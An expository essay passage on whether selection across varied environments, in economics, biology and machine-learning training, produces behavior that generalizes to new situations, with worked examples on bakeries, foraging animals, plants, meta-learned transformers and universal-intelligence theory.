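# Does selection across many environments produce behavior that generalizes to new ones?

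## What does selection explain, and why might a wider range of environments help?

Selection, broadly, is any process that tries out variants in some environment, keeps the ones that do well and discards the rest. Firms go through it in competition, organisms in natural selection, and candidate versions of a machine-learning system in training. What survives often looks purposeful. Leaves grow thickest where the light is, and a bakery charges roughly the price that earns it the most. Someone can predict such behavior without knowing how the plant or the bakery works inside, by assuming that it maximizes a stated objective, such as light or profit. This kind of prediction is an *as-if optimizer prediction*.

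These predictions take little effort and are often right in familiar conditions, but they are less reliable in unfamiliar ones. Selection acts only on what variants did in the *selecting environments*, the situations in which they were tested. If those environments were few and alike, the survivors may have only a habit that happened to suit them, and predictions that assume maximization will fail once the habit no longer suits the situation. One reply is that testing across very different environments should weed out mere habits and leave a general capacity to adapt, so that the optimizer description would also be accurate in new situations.

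### Alchian's survivors and Friedman's maximizers

The classic statement of the argument comes from economics, where it began as a response to a problem with profit maximization. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that a manager choosing between two plans faces overlapping ranges of possible outcomes. The plan with the higher average may also carry the higher risk of ruin, and nobody can know beforehand which plan will earn more. The manager therefore can't use "maximize profit" as a rule for choosing between them.

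Alchian looked at the market instead of the manager. Firms that make profits survive and those that make losses go out of business, whatever their managers' reasoning. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road has gas can predict where travelers will still be moving later, even though none of them chose the road for that reason. If the gas stations move to another road, the travelers still moving will be on that road instead, though no traveler has changed course.

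Selection favors the better competitors, which may not be the best possible ones. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success," Alchian wrote, and he compared the market to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. He also thought luck could play a large part. Long survival is weak evidence of skill unless we know how many competitors started. In his example, two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. If they tossed once a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

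Milton Friedman's essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953) made a stronger claim than Alchian's, that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their goods and had worked out the most profitable course. In his best-known example, an expert billiard player likewise shoots as if he knew the mathematics of the table, and would not be an expert otherwise. Even if the immediate cause of a firm's conduct is "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", the firm gains resources to expand whenever that conduct matches informed maximization and loses them whenever it does not. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a journal's special issue, calls Alchian's version "much milder" because it implies only relative superiority, while Friedman's implies optimization.

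The gap between better and best matters little while conditions are stable but a good deal when they change, and economists mostly want to forecast the effects of change. Conjectures and Refutations' *Milton Friedman's Methodology Essay* (2020), a critical blog post, quotes Friedman's description of the discipline's task as making "correct predictions about the consequences of any change in circumstances". Alchian was more cautious. He thought confidence about the effects of a higher tax or minimum wage should depend on how close firms had been to the optimum beforehand, and that an economist who expects responses to converge on the ideal one "may be pushing his luck too far". Friedman did not claim that a hypothesis of this kind holds everywhere. He held that stating the circumstances in which it works is part of the hypothesis, but he gave no general way of finding them.

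An industry can respond to a change in its environment even if no single firm does. In one of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every businessman insists that he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that use less labor per unit of capital still have lower costs, so more of them survive, and selection under the new wage shifts the industry's average as the textbook predicts. This shift takes time and requires a varied population, but it doesn't require any firm to be flexible. For the same prediction to hold for a given firm next month, before selection has had time to act, the firm itself must adjust. Alchian's argument supports the long-run prediction far better than the short-run one, which may be why, as *One analogy can hide another* (2009) observes, both evolutionary economists and defenders of maximization claim his paper as their own.

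### The objection: survivors carry rules

Sidney Winter, then a graduate student at Yale, built simple models of an industry under selection to test Friedman's claim. He presented them in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he reported that Friedman's conclusion was sensitive to several assumptions that Friedman never mentioned.

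Winter's argument, as Tokumaru reconstructs it in *Innovation and Organization*, separates an action from the rule that produces it. A firm's rule might be "add 20 percent to average cost", and its action is the resulting price. Selection works on the results of actions. In Winter's model, firms with positive profits reinvest and grow, and firms with losses shrink, until every remaining firm earns zero economic profit, meaning profit after a normal return on capital. At that point, some survivors follow the profit-maximizing rule, while others follow different rules that happen to give the same action at the going price, so selection cannot separate the two groups. Competition would remove the second group only if conditions changed radically and stayed changed for long enough, and Winter saw no assurance of either.

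Tokumaru takes from Edith Penrose's 1952 criticism of Alchian the point that selection needs some continuity in how firms behave, because a firm that acts at random today and differently tomorrow offers nothing to select. Winter's rules supply that continuity, but it also means that firms keep following a rule unchanged in conditions it does not suit. Penrose also objected that firms affect their surroundings as well as being affected by them, so even an economist who knows today's conditions of survival cannot say which firms will survive once everyone has reacted.

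Winter and Richard Nelson later built a theory on such rules, which they called routines, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their picture of the firm owed much to researchers at Carnegie who had observed companies directly. In Winter's summary of that work, large companies set prices, output and inputs through standard operating procedures and local negotiation, rather than by weighing the alternatives case by case. He does not think this is necessarily bad management, since executives who let daily operations run on "automatic pilot" can attend to other things.

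Alchian had already explained that many such routines arise when firms copy whatever visibly successful firms are doing, and the copied practices become conventional markups and orthodox accounting ratios. He added that success often depends on a willingness to drop the rule when conditions change. Later work on organizations uses the term "competency trap" for cases where skills that a firm learned under old conditions become a handicap under new ones. According to *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, William Barnett's research found that exposure to competition made organizations perform better, but that what they had learned backfired when conditions changed.

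### Two bakeries

A small example shows how completely a habit can pass for optimization. Two bakeries in separate towns sell the same cake, which costs $10 to make. Each competes with a local supermarket, so customers are quick to leave: a price rise of 1 percent loses about 6 percent of sales. Economists call that figure the elasticity of demand, written ε. If the bakery sells *A* × *p*^(−ε) cakes at price *p*, and each costs *c*, its profit before overheads is (*p* − *c*) × *A* × *p*^(−ε). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best price:

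*p* = *c* × ε / (ε − 1)

With ε at 6, the best price is 1.2 times cost, or $12. One baker works this out from her sales records every month, while the other adds 20 percent to cost because his father did.

| Situation | Best price | Recalculating bakery | Fixed-markup bakery | Fixed-markup profit as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost $10, ε = 6 | $12 | $12 | $12 | 100% |
| Cost rises to $15, ε = 6 | $18 | $18 | $18 | 100% |
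| Cost $10, supermarket closes, ε = 3 | $15 | $15 | $12 | 78% |

When flour becomes expensive (second row), both bakeries raise their prices by the right amount. Both increases match what an economist would predict by assuming that bakers maximize profit, so even the fixed markup looks like adaptation. The two bakeries' prices differ only when the supermarket closes and customers have fewer places to go. The best price is then $15, but the second baker still charges $12.

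Whether the market then corrects him depends on his overheads. If they take more than 78 percent of the best attainable profit, he runs at a loss and eventually closes. If they take half, he can go on undercharging indefinitely, because he meets Alchian's test of positive profits. Before the supermarket closed, he may have been the fitter of the two, since keeping and studying sales records takes time and brought no benefit while ε stayed at 6.

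### What the breadth reply has to show

If supermarkets had been opening and closing in such towns for generations, and overheads were high, most bakers with a single fixed markup would have gone out of business. Likewise, according to the breadth reply, habits that fit only one environment die out when the selecting environments vary enough.

This reply is good but limited, and human psychology lends it some support. Winter quotes the psychologists Bargh and Chartrand, who hold that a response becomes automatic when someone uses the same mental steps often and consistently under the same circumstances. A baker whose circumstances keep changing should therefore find it harder to form a habit.

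But the reply depends on two claims, and the history of supermarkets establishes neither. The first is that broad selection produces a general capacity. A baker could survive without one by following a list with two entries, a markup of 20 percent when there is a supermarket and 50 percent when there is none. He would charge the best price in every situation in which bakers had been selected. If a small grocery then opens and ε settles at 4, the best markup is 33 percent, but his list has no entry for that situation.

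Changeable conditions can reward slack as well as calculation. In a 1986 simulation by Ulrich Witt, which Tokumaru reports, profit-maximizing firms earned the most but survived less well than firms that followed adaptive rules. The maximizers ran at almost exactly the ideal scale, so they had no margin left when demand changed unexpectedly.

The reply also requires the capacity to work in situations that selection never tested. The recalculating baker copes with the grocery, but her formula treats each month's demand as independent of last month's price. If customers begin to remember a price rise and stay away afterwards, today's price will affect tomorrow's sales, and her calculations will be wrong until something revises the formula. Nelson and Winter did allow for routines that modify other routines, and these are the most likely form of a general capacity inside a firm. However, they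 are still routines with a history, and Tokumaru notes that changing one routine can upset others closely tied to it, with unintended results.

The two claims call for different evidence. Models in which constant novelty favors animals with preferences over animals with a stock of ready responses are relevant to whether a general capacity arises at all. To learn whether such a capacity carries over to new situations, we can look to experiments that put professional players into unfamiliar games.

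### Kinds of novelty, kinds of breadth

How much the reply has to explain depends on how new the situation is. The mildest novelty is a *new draw*, an unseen case from the same distribution as the environments where selection took place. For example, a woman who has commuted across one city for ten years easily handles an arrangement of cars she has never seen before.

A *new combination* puts familiar parts together in a way the agent has never met. The same driver has towed a trailer and driven on snow, but never both at once. The driver may handle each well and still fail at both together, because on snow a trailer can push a braking car sideways.

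*New structure* is the strongest kind of novelty, in which the situation has rules or features that the selecting environments did not contain. For example, when a driver used to driving on the right arrives in a country that drives on the left, her reflexes at junctions are now wrong.

The grade a situation gets depends on the agent's history. For someone who grew up driving on both sides of the English Channel, left-hand traffic is one more draw. The grade also depends on how one lists the parts of a situation. Someone who counts "side of the road" as an ordinary adjustable feature might call the same trip a new combination. A claim that an agent handled new structure therefore means little unless whoever makes it says which features the earlier environments had and which of them varied.

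*Breadth*, the variety of the selecting environments, can also mean different things. It can mean the number of environments, so a cook who has worked in thirty kitchens has broader experience than one who has worked in three. It can mean how much the environments differ, so working in a hospital, a ship and a sushi bar gives a cook broader experience than working in thirty branches of one burger chain. Or it can mean which features vary independently. Suppose every large kitchen the cook has known had gas stoves and every small one had electric. However many kitchens there were, he could not have learned from them whether his timing depends on the stove or on the size of the room. He could find out by working in a few small kitchens with gas stoves.

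The bakers show how much these measures can differ. A trade that has survived a thousand flour prices, from very low to very high, scores well on both the number of environments and the distance between them. Yet both bakers have identical records, because the one condition that would separate them, how readily customers leave, never changed. A single supermarket closing changes that condition and reveals the difference between the bakers.

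## What does selection over many environments favor, and what does it leave open?

A simple formula shows what selection over a varied range can and cannot tell apart. Let a *policy*, written π, be a complete account of what an agent would do in response to anything it might observe. Let *V*(π, *e*) be the payoff that the policy earns in environment *e*, and let *p*(*e*) be the frequency of that environment among the selecting environments. Given enough variants and enough time, selection favors the policy with the highest average payoff:

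average payoff of π = Σ *p*(*e*) × *V*(π, *e*), summed over all environments *e*

A policy that scores high in one environment and close to zero in nineteen others has a low average, so selecting for a high average across varied environments works against narrow habits. But selecting on the average can't distinguish between the two bakers' pricing rules, because they differed only in conditions that had never occurred.

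### Acting on the old odds

Most agents can observe something about their surroundings before they act. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, asked how selection would shape an animal's response to such cues. His example is an animal that forages among snakes and leopards. Its payoffs, in offspring, are as follows:

| Action | No predator (1/2 of cases) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
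|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the animal gets a reliable alarm when a predator is near, but the alarm is the same for snakes and leopards. An animal that always stays put averages 5 offspring. One that stays put until the alarm and then flees averages 5.67, and one that climbs at the alarm averages 6.33. Climbing does better than fleeing because two-thirds of alarms are for snakes, so after an alarm climbing yields 8/3 offspring on average and fleeing yields 4/3.

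A Bayesian would choose the same way. Bayesians start with a probability for each state of the world (the prior), revise it by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, and take the action with the highest expected payoff. Okasha proved that the match is general. The average payoff splits into one part for each cue *c*:

Σ *p*(*e*) × *p*(*c* | *e*) × *V*(action on *c*, *e*)

An animal's action on one cue doesn't affect the other parts, so the best policy maximizes each part separately. By Bayes' rule, *p*(*e*) × *p*(*c* | *e*) is proportional to the probability of environment *e* given the cue. The best action on each cue is therefore the one a Bayesian would take with the true frequencies as a prior, and any other policy has a lower average.

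The animal need not have beliefs for this to hold. Okasha points out that a simple reflex can carry out the optimal policy, and climbing at every alarm is such a reflex. But the result ties behavior to past frequencies. If leopards become three times as common as snakes, fleeing at the alarm yields 1.75 offspring and climbing yields 1, but an animal with the reflex still climbs. To predict this correctly, a forecaster has to assume that the animal maximizes offspring under the odds its ancestors faced rather than the new odds.

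*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result for networks trained on many tasks instead of one, a method called meta-learning. Each round of training clears the network's memory, draws a task with probability *p*(*e*), runs the network on data from that task and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error. Over many rounds this minimizes the average error, which is the formula above with errors in place of payoffs. The network isn't told which task produced the data, so it can do well only by predicting what usually follows such data across all the tasks that could have produced them. The best such prediction is the Bayesian one, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into the network.

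Coin tosses make a convenient test. Suppose the training coins' biases, meaning their probabilities of heads, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the ideal forecast for heads on the next toss is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For 5 heads in 32 tosses that is 17.6 percent, slightly above the observed 15.6 percent because the spread of biases in training still has a small effect. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on such sequences. They had it continue a sequence with 5 heads in 32 tosses many times and recorded the share of heads in each completed sequence. The spread of these shares closely matched the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the coin's bias. When the network generated sequences with no initial tosses, the shares were spread evenly, like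 the biases of the training coins.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, had earlier compared an older type of network with the Bayes-optimal agent on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks. In the gambling tasks, the network chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Its behavior was almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agent's. The researchers picked these small problems because they could compute the ideal answer. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports an equally close match for a transformer trained on a mixture of task families.

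Like the climbing animal, trained networks keep acting on the odds they were trained on. The networks in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) learned to use task descriptions that were relevant in 90 percent of training cases. In a test where every description was relevant, they still gave the descriptions a weight of about 0.88 and gained only 60 percent as much from them as a Bayes-optimal predictor did. Nothing in a description showed that descriptions were now relevant more often.

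Even familiar environments can cause errors if their frequencies change. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues tried to adapt networks trained on coins of every bias to a world with only two kinds of coin, one landing heads 20 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the coin is almost certainly the second kind, so the right forecast for heads on the next toss is about 80 percent. A network that still starts by assuming that every bias is equally likely forecasts 67 percent. None of the opening sequences that the researchers put before the tosses made the networks optimal in the two-coin world, but further training of the weights could.

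### Three plants on a hillside

Reading cues takes resources, and cues are sometimes wrong, so whether selection favors a flexible type depends on the numbers. For example, an annual plant might live on a hillside where half the patches are dry (environment A), half are wet (environment B), and seeds land at random. A deep-rooted specialist leaves 10 seeds in a dry patch and 1 in a wet one. A shallow-rooted specialist leaves 1 in a dry patch and 10 in a wet one. A generalist with medium roots leaves 6 in either.

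A plastic plant senses moisture as it sprouts and grows deep or shallow roots to match. Its sensor is right 90 percent of the time, and building it reduces the plant's output by one seed. The plastic plant therefore averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 − 1 = 8.1 seeds, compared with 5.5 for the specialist and 6 for the generalist.

More generally, a plastic plant that has cue accuracy *q* and gives up *k* seeds to be plastic averages 1 + 9*q* − *k* seeds. It averages more seeds than the generalist when *q* is greater than (5 + *k*)/9.

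| Dry patches | Cue accuracy | Cost in seeds | Specialist | Generalist | Plastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1 | 5.5 | 6 | **8.1** |
| 50% | 70% | 1 | 5.5 | 6 | **6.3** |
| 50% | 60% | 1 | 5.5 | **6** | 5.4 |
| 50% | 90% | 3.5 | 5.5 | **6** | 5.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | **9.1** | 6 | 8.1 |

In the last row the specialist wins because dry patches are so common, even though the hillside still has both kinds of patch and the sensor is as accurate as before. Okasha's theorem explains why. When 90 percent of patches are dry, a reading of "wet" from a sensor that errs 10 percent of the time leaves the odds even, and the best response is to hedge with medium roots. A plant that did this would average 9.19 seeds, only 0.09 more than the specialist, before subtracting the one seed it gives up to have the sensor.

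Plasticity needs environments that differ from one another and occur at reasonably balanced frequencies. In *Do I build or do I move?*, Scheiner, Barfield and Holt call the extreme case, a plastic type that produces the best trait in every environment, an "ideal" generalist. Such individuals are rare in nature, which suggests that plasticity often has substantial costs and limits.

### A patch that no plant has met

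Suppose the sea floods part of the hillside and leaves the soil salty (environment C). None of these plants' ancestors grew in salty soil, so *p*(C) is zero. However well a plant would do there, its result is multiplied by zero and adds nothing to its average.

Imagine two lines of plants that adjust their root depth to the water they sense. One senses how much water the soil contains, and the other senses how easily water enters its roots. In soil that isn't salty, the two sensors always agree, so both lines average 8.1 seeds. Salty soil can hold plenty of water that roots struggle to absorb. There, the first line senses "wet" and grows shallow roots, while the second senses "dry" and grows deep ones.

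If fresh groundwater lies below the salt, the deep-rooted line thrives and the other dies out. The shallow-rooted line thrives instead if the salt has risen from below. Selection could not have favored either line for its response to salt, however many generations the plants spent in wet and dry patches. It may still have eliminated one of the lines for an unrelated reason. If the first sensor took slightly fewer resources to build, it would have spread, and its response to salt would have spread with it.

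*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about language models. The training error "places no restriction" on a network's predictions for inputs with zero probability in training. The network still gives an answer for such inputs, but the answer depends on how its architecture extends what it learned, which is part of its inductive bias.

Even so, networks' answers can be fairly predictable close to the training cases, and less so further out. Tong and colleagues trained five small transformers on arithmetic tasks, then shifted an instruction step by step away from one used in training. They compared the networks' answers with those of a Bayesian reference predictor that extended smoothly to the new instructions. At a quarter of the usual distance between training instructions, the largest gaps in probability averaged between 0.06 and 0.13, depending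 on how many worked examples came with the instruction. At half that distance, they averaged between 0.14 and 0.32.

How much it matters that a task had zero weight in training also depends on how the task is new. A coin with a bias of exactly 0.3141 may never have come up in training, but the network was trained on coins with biases on either side, so this coin is only a new draw, and Genewein and colleagues do not count it as substantially novel. Tong and colleagues show that a long task with zero weight in training may also be manageable if someone supplies a plan that breaks it into familiar steps. The errors of the steps add up, so a single unfamiliar step can ruin the result. Transformers sometimes do better than the theory requires, since with enough training tasks they handle new ones that the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training set would not.

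Salty soil is new structure, and the formula gives no help there. It doesn't even favor caution. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Bayes-optimal agents "act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known", whereas people tend to avoid options whose odds they don't know. An agent that recognized the limits of its experience might leave its roots medium-length in strange soil, but selection on dry and wet patches doesn't favor this.

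### Good years and bad years

On the hillside, some plants land in good patches and others in bad ones, and in a large population their luck averages out. If the whole hillside is instead dry in some years and wet in others, a line's total growth is the product of its yearly yields. Over one dry and one wet year, the deep-rooted line grows by a factor of 10 × 1 = 10, the same as growing by a factor of about 3.2 each year. This figure, the square root of 10, is the *geometric mean* of the two yields. The generalist's geometric mean is 6.

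The type that averages more seeds a year can even end up with fewer descendants. Suppose the generalist leaves 5 seeds a year, less than the specialist's average of 5.5. After five dry years and five wet ones, the specialist has multiplied by 100,000 and the generalist by almost 10 million.

Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, explains when each kind of mean applies. If each organism runs its own independent risk, such as meeting a predator, selection in a large population favors the highest arithmetic mean. If all of them share the risk, as in a harsh winter, selection favors the highest value of

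Σ *p*(*s*) × log *r*(*s*)

where *r*(*s*) is the average number of offspring that a type leaves in state *s*. Maximizing this sum is the same as maximizing the geometric mean. Most real risks are partly individual and partly shared, and the formula covers those too.

The plastic plant's long-run growth depends on whether its errors are shared. If each plant misreads the soil independently, about 90 percent of them are right every year and the line grows by a factor of 8.1 a year. If instead a storm misleads every plant in one year out of ten, the line dies out in the first such year, because the wrong roots yield 1 seed and the sensor reduces the yield by 1. The arithmetic mean of its yearly growth is still 8.1. If the sensor reduced the yield by only half a seed, the line would survive, with a geometric mean of about 7.1.

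Shared risk can also favor individuals that act against the odds. Suppose that 60 percent of years are dry, and that plants can grow only deep or shallow roots and cannot sense which kind of year is coming. A seed with deep roots can expect 6.4 offspring and one with shallow roots 4.6, so a seed that maximized its own expected offspring would grow deep roots. A line that always does so grows in the long run by a factor of about 4 a year. A line in which each seed has a 62 percent chance of growing deep roots grows by a factor of 5.6. Biologists call this bet-hedging. An as-if optimizer prediction that assumes each seed maximizes its own expected offspring will be wrong for 38 percent of the seeds, so the prediction has to use the line's long-run growth as the objective.

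Okasha reports another way to describe this, found by the biologist John McNamara. Selection under shared risk acts as if it maximized the arithmetic mean under distorted probabilities. Each state's distorted probability is its true probability divided by the population's average offspring in that state, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Bad years therefore get more weight than their frequency would give them. If every plant on the hillside has deep roots, and dry and wet years are equally common, a new variant fares as though 10 years in 11 were wet. The prior that best predicts behavior can thus differ from the frequencies in the organism's history.

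Ordinary network training averages errors over tasks, so it doesn't penalize variance in this way. Ortega and colleagues warn that the resulting strategies are insensitive to risk and brittle when the training model is wrong. Firms in Winter's model are more like the plants, since a bad year shrinks the capital that all later growth comes from.

### Rare environments

An environment that makes up one case in a thousand has only a little weight, because improving a policy's payoff there by one unit raises its average payoff by only 0.001.

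In principle, rarity need not be a serious handicap, because an ideal Bayesian predictor copes well with rare environments. Ortega and colleagues give a standard bound on its total regret in environment *e*, compared with a predictor that knew the environment from the start. The regret is at most log₂(1/*p*(*e*)) bits, however long the sequence runs. One bit is the penalty for giving a probability of one-half to something that then happens.

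The bound holds because the Bayesian's probability for any sequence is a sum over environments. One term in that sum is *p*(*e*) times the better-informed predictor's probability, so the sum is at least that large. An ideal predictor's regret is therefore at most about 10 bits in an environment with a frequency of one in a thousand, and about 20 bits at one in a million. At a frequency of zero, there is no limit.

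Actual selection is less efficient, because it has to find good policies by trial. If an environment comes up once in a million tasks on average and training draws 100,000 tasks, there is a 90 percent chance that training never includes it. Similarly, a mutation that helps by 1 percent in an environment that one organism in 10,000 meets has an average advantage of one in a million, so in all but very large populations chance usually determines whether it spreads.

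*Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* (Draghi, 2021) simulated evolution with one common environment and one rare one. In one set of runs, organisms met the rare environment a quarter of the time. A separate set of 100 genes governed performance in each environment, so a gain in one did not reduce performance in the other, and a population could in principle have become excellent in both. But a gene variant that gave a 1 percent advantage in the common environment had an effective advantage of about 0.75 percent, three times that of an equally good variant for the rare environment. Adaptation to the rare environment therefore lagged.

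When Draghi let organisms evolve a preference for one habitat, the lag could reinforce itself. Once fitness was lower in the rare environment, organisms that avoided it did better, even though searching for another place carried a risk of death. Fewer organisms then lived in the rare environment, which further weakened selection for performance there. Populations could get stuck as specialists even though a superior generalist was possible. The effect was strongest when organisms inherited the genes for both environments as a block. A species can therefore evolve in two environments and adapt well to only one. Counting environments overstates breadth when a few of them make up most of the cases.

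### Could the range include everything?

Selecting over every possible environment, with equal weight on each, does not solve the problem of omitted environments. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in "No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization" (1997) that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem, if every problem has the same weight.

Short sequences show why. There are eight possible three-digit sequences of zeros and ones. Two begin 1, 1, and one of these ends in 1 and the other in 0. Predicting that the pattern will continue is right for one of the two, and so is predicting that it will break. The same holds for every other beginning, so across all eight sequences no rule for predicting the third digit beats any other.

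Selection over such a range could not favor any rule, because every rule would have the same average and past success would carry no information about future success. On the hillside, if a damp reading were as likely to mean dry soil as wet, the sensor would be no better than a coin toss, and the plastic plant's average would fall to 4.5 seeds. Adding environments helps only if they have something in common that a policy can exploit.

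The usual reply is that the real world does have such regularities. Damp soil tends to stay damp for a while, and an object that was heavy yesterday is generally heavy today. The theorem's equal weights do not describe a world like this, so some policies are better than others. I think that reply is correct, but it leaves open which regularities a new environment will share with the old ones. A theory can also cover only some kinds of new environment. The economist Arthur Robson's theorem, for example, allows every probability distribution, but only over familiar outcomes.

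Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to include all environments without making them equal. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as the ability to do well in a wide range of environments, and takes the range to be every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable. Their score for a policy is

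Σ 2^(−*K*(*e*)) × *V*(π, *e*)

where *K*(*e*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes environment *e*. Each additional bit halves the weight. This is the formula from the start of the section with simplicity in place of frequency, and no computable environment drops out of it.

The weighting explains why ordinary guesses are reasonable. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, though Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. A good policy under this weighting may still fail in a particular case. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn. He hands over every note to which the player says yes, but shoots a player who says yes to the thirteenth. An intelligent player learns to say yes and dies, while a less intelligent player who misses the pattern may say no and live.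 The range includes environments with such traps, but describing the exception requires a longer program, so they usually have less weight than the same environments without it.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Measuring simplicity by program length also raises a technical difficulty, because the length depends on the computer language, or *reference machine*, the program is written for. A world that takes a thousand bits to describe in one language may take three in another. When the task is only to predict a sequence that a program could generate, switching machines changes the guaranteed limit on errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such guarantee exists for agents that act.

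Their proof works for any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reference machine gives 10/11 of the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever once it acts. All other worlds share the remaining 1/11, so an agent that acts can expect a reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09. As long as the expected reward for doing nothing stays above 0.1, the agent that maximizes expected reward does nothing. Experience cannot correct this, because the heavily weighted world looks exactly like a normal one until the agent acts.

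With a suitable choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as one likes. An agent that is ideal for one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter considered allowing only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short program, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

They also proved a result that closely resembles the no-free-lunch theorem and doesn't require weighting the environments. Across all computable environments, no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. For any two different policies, one can construct an environment that rewards the first forever and gives the second nothing from the point where they first differ. A comparison across all environments can therefore show that a flexible agent is better than a rigid one only if the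 environments are weighted. For a selected agent, those weights come from the particular environments in its history.

A partial remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter cite an agent of this kind whose average performance approaches the best achievable for any reference machine. To do this, it has to try actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because once it can't escape, even a very low reward is the best achievable.

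## When does a general capacity beat a list of specific responses?

A baker who uses one markup in towns with a supermarket and another in towns without one earns as much as a baker who calculates the markup for each town, until a small grocery opens. Whether calculating is worth the effort depends on how often new situations arise. Several economists have modeled worlds in which they keep arising, and in some of these models the whole population ends up with the general capacity.

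### Berries and honey

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, looked for a biological reason why animals have preferences when genes could prescribe their actions directly. The animal in his model faces a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options with random payoffs and unknown odds. It has experienced every possible outcome before, but never with these odds.

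Suppose finding berries adds 1 unit to an animal's expected offspring and finding honey adds 3. One slope always has berries. The other has honey with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, so it is better when *p* is above 1/3. If an animal's genes always send it to the same slope, that slope is the better one only while *p* stays on the same side of 1/3. An animal that values honey three times as much as berries can try both slopes and settle on the one that has given it more value.

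Robson's rule of thumb does this in two stages. The animal first alternates between the options and keeps a running total of the difference in payoffs. When the total reaches a set size, the animal commits to the option that is ahead. The rule involves no beliefs about probabilities, yet an animal that combines it with the right utilities adapts quickly to any unknown distribution and behaves optimally in evolutionary terms.

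Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare selection to the owner of a firm who leaves daily decisions to a manager, the animal. How much a food contributes to reproduction changes little over many generations, so selection can build it into the animal's tastes. These tastes guide the animal better than anything it could learn from its own few offspring. But the location of food changes from week to week, too fast for selection to follow, so the animal has to find that out for itself.

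Robson also proved that, conversely, any rule that gives the best result for all distributions makes choices that imply this same utility function. In the example, an animal that chooses correctly at every value of *p* must switch slopes at exactly 1/3, and only an animal that acts as if honey were worth three times as much as berries switches there. Repeating the argument for every other food gives the whole utility function. This result is only about choices, but predicting that an animal will be an as-if optimizer requires nothing more.

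But the converse requires success for *all* distributions, and selection happens in only some of them. If *p* was only ever 0.2 or 0.6, an animal that valued honey anywhere between 1.7 and 5 times as much as berries always chose correctly. An animal that valued honey twice as much would survive, but would choose the wrong slope when *p* was 0.45, getting 1 instead of 1.35. Adding more extreme conditions, such as 0.01 and 0.99, wouldn't eliminate this animal. Adding 0.3 and 0.35 would, because only animals that valued honey between 2.9 and 3.3 times as much as berries would choose correctly in both. Selection is weak there, though, because at 0.35 the better slope yields only 1.05 against 1. As with the two bakers, a wide range of conditions can lack the ones that separate right values from wrong ones.

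Robson's model covers familiar outcomes combined with new odds. The theorem does not apply to a fruit that no ancestor ever ate, because that fruit has no inherited utility.

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003), a critique of Robson's work, Vromen objects that the rule of thumb is less simple than it looks. Keeping a faultless running total over a long trial period takes a good memory, which distant ancestors may have lacked. Vromen suggests a rule that needs no memory, in which an animal stays with an option until a result fails to satisfy it. If only honey satisfies the animal, and *p* is 1/2, it spends a third of its time on the berry slope and averages 1.33 units instead of 1.5. Its utilities are correct, so the shortfall is entirely due to its poor memory. Vromen concludes that Robson has explained the value of intelligence more than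 the origin of preferences. I think this is right about the rule of thumb, and it means that the general capacity includes more than the utility function.

### Twenty dishes

Knowing one's own preferences isn't enough when the result also depends on someone else's choice. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014), a draft of an article published in 2016, extended the argument to such cases.

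For example, Ann chooses a restaurant, and Ben then chooses one dish there for both of them. Ann knows how much she likes each dish but not what Ben likes. Tonight one restaurant offers curry, worth 5 to Ann, and liver, worth 1. The other offers pizza, worth 3, and soup, worth 2. Ann should choose the first restaurant if Ben prefers curry to liver, and the second if he prefers liver.

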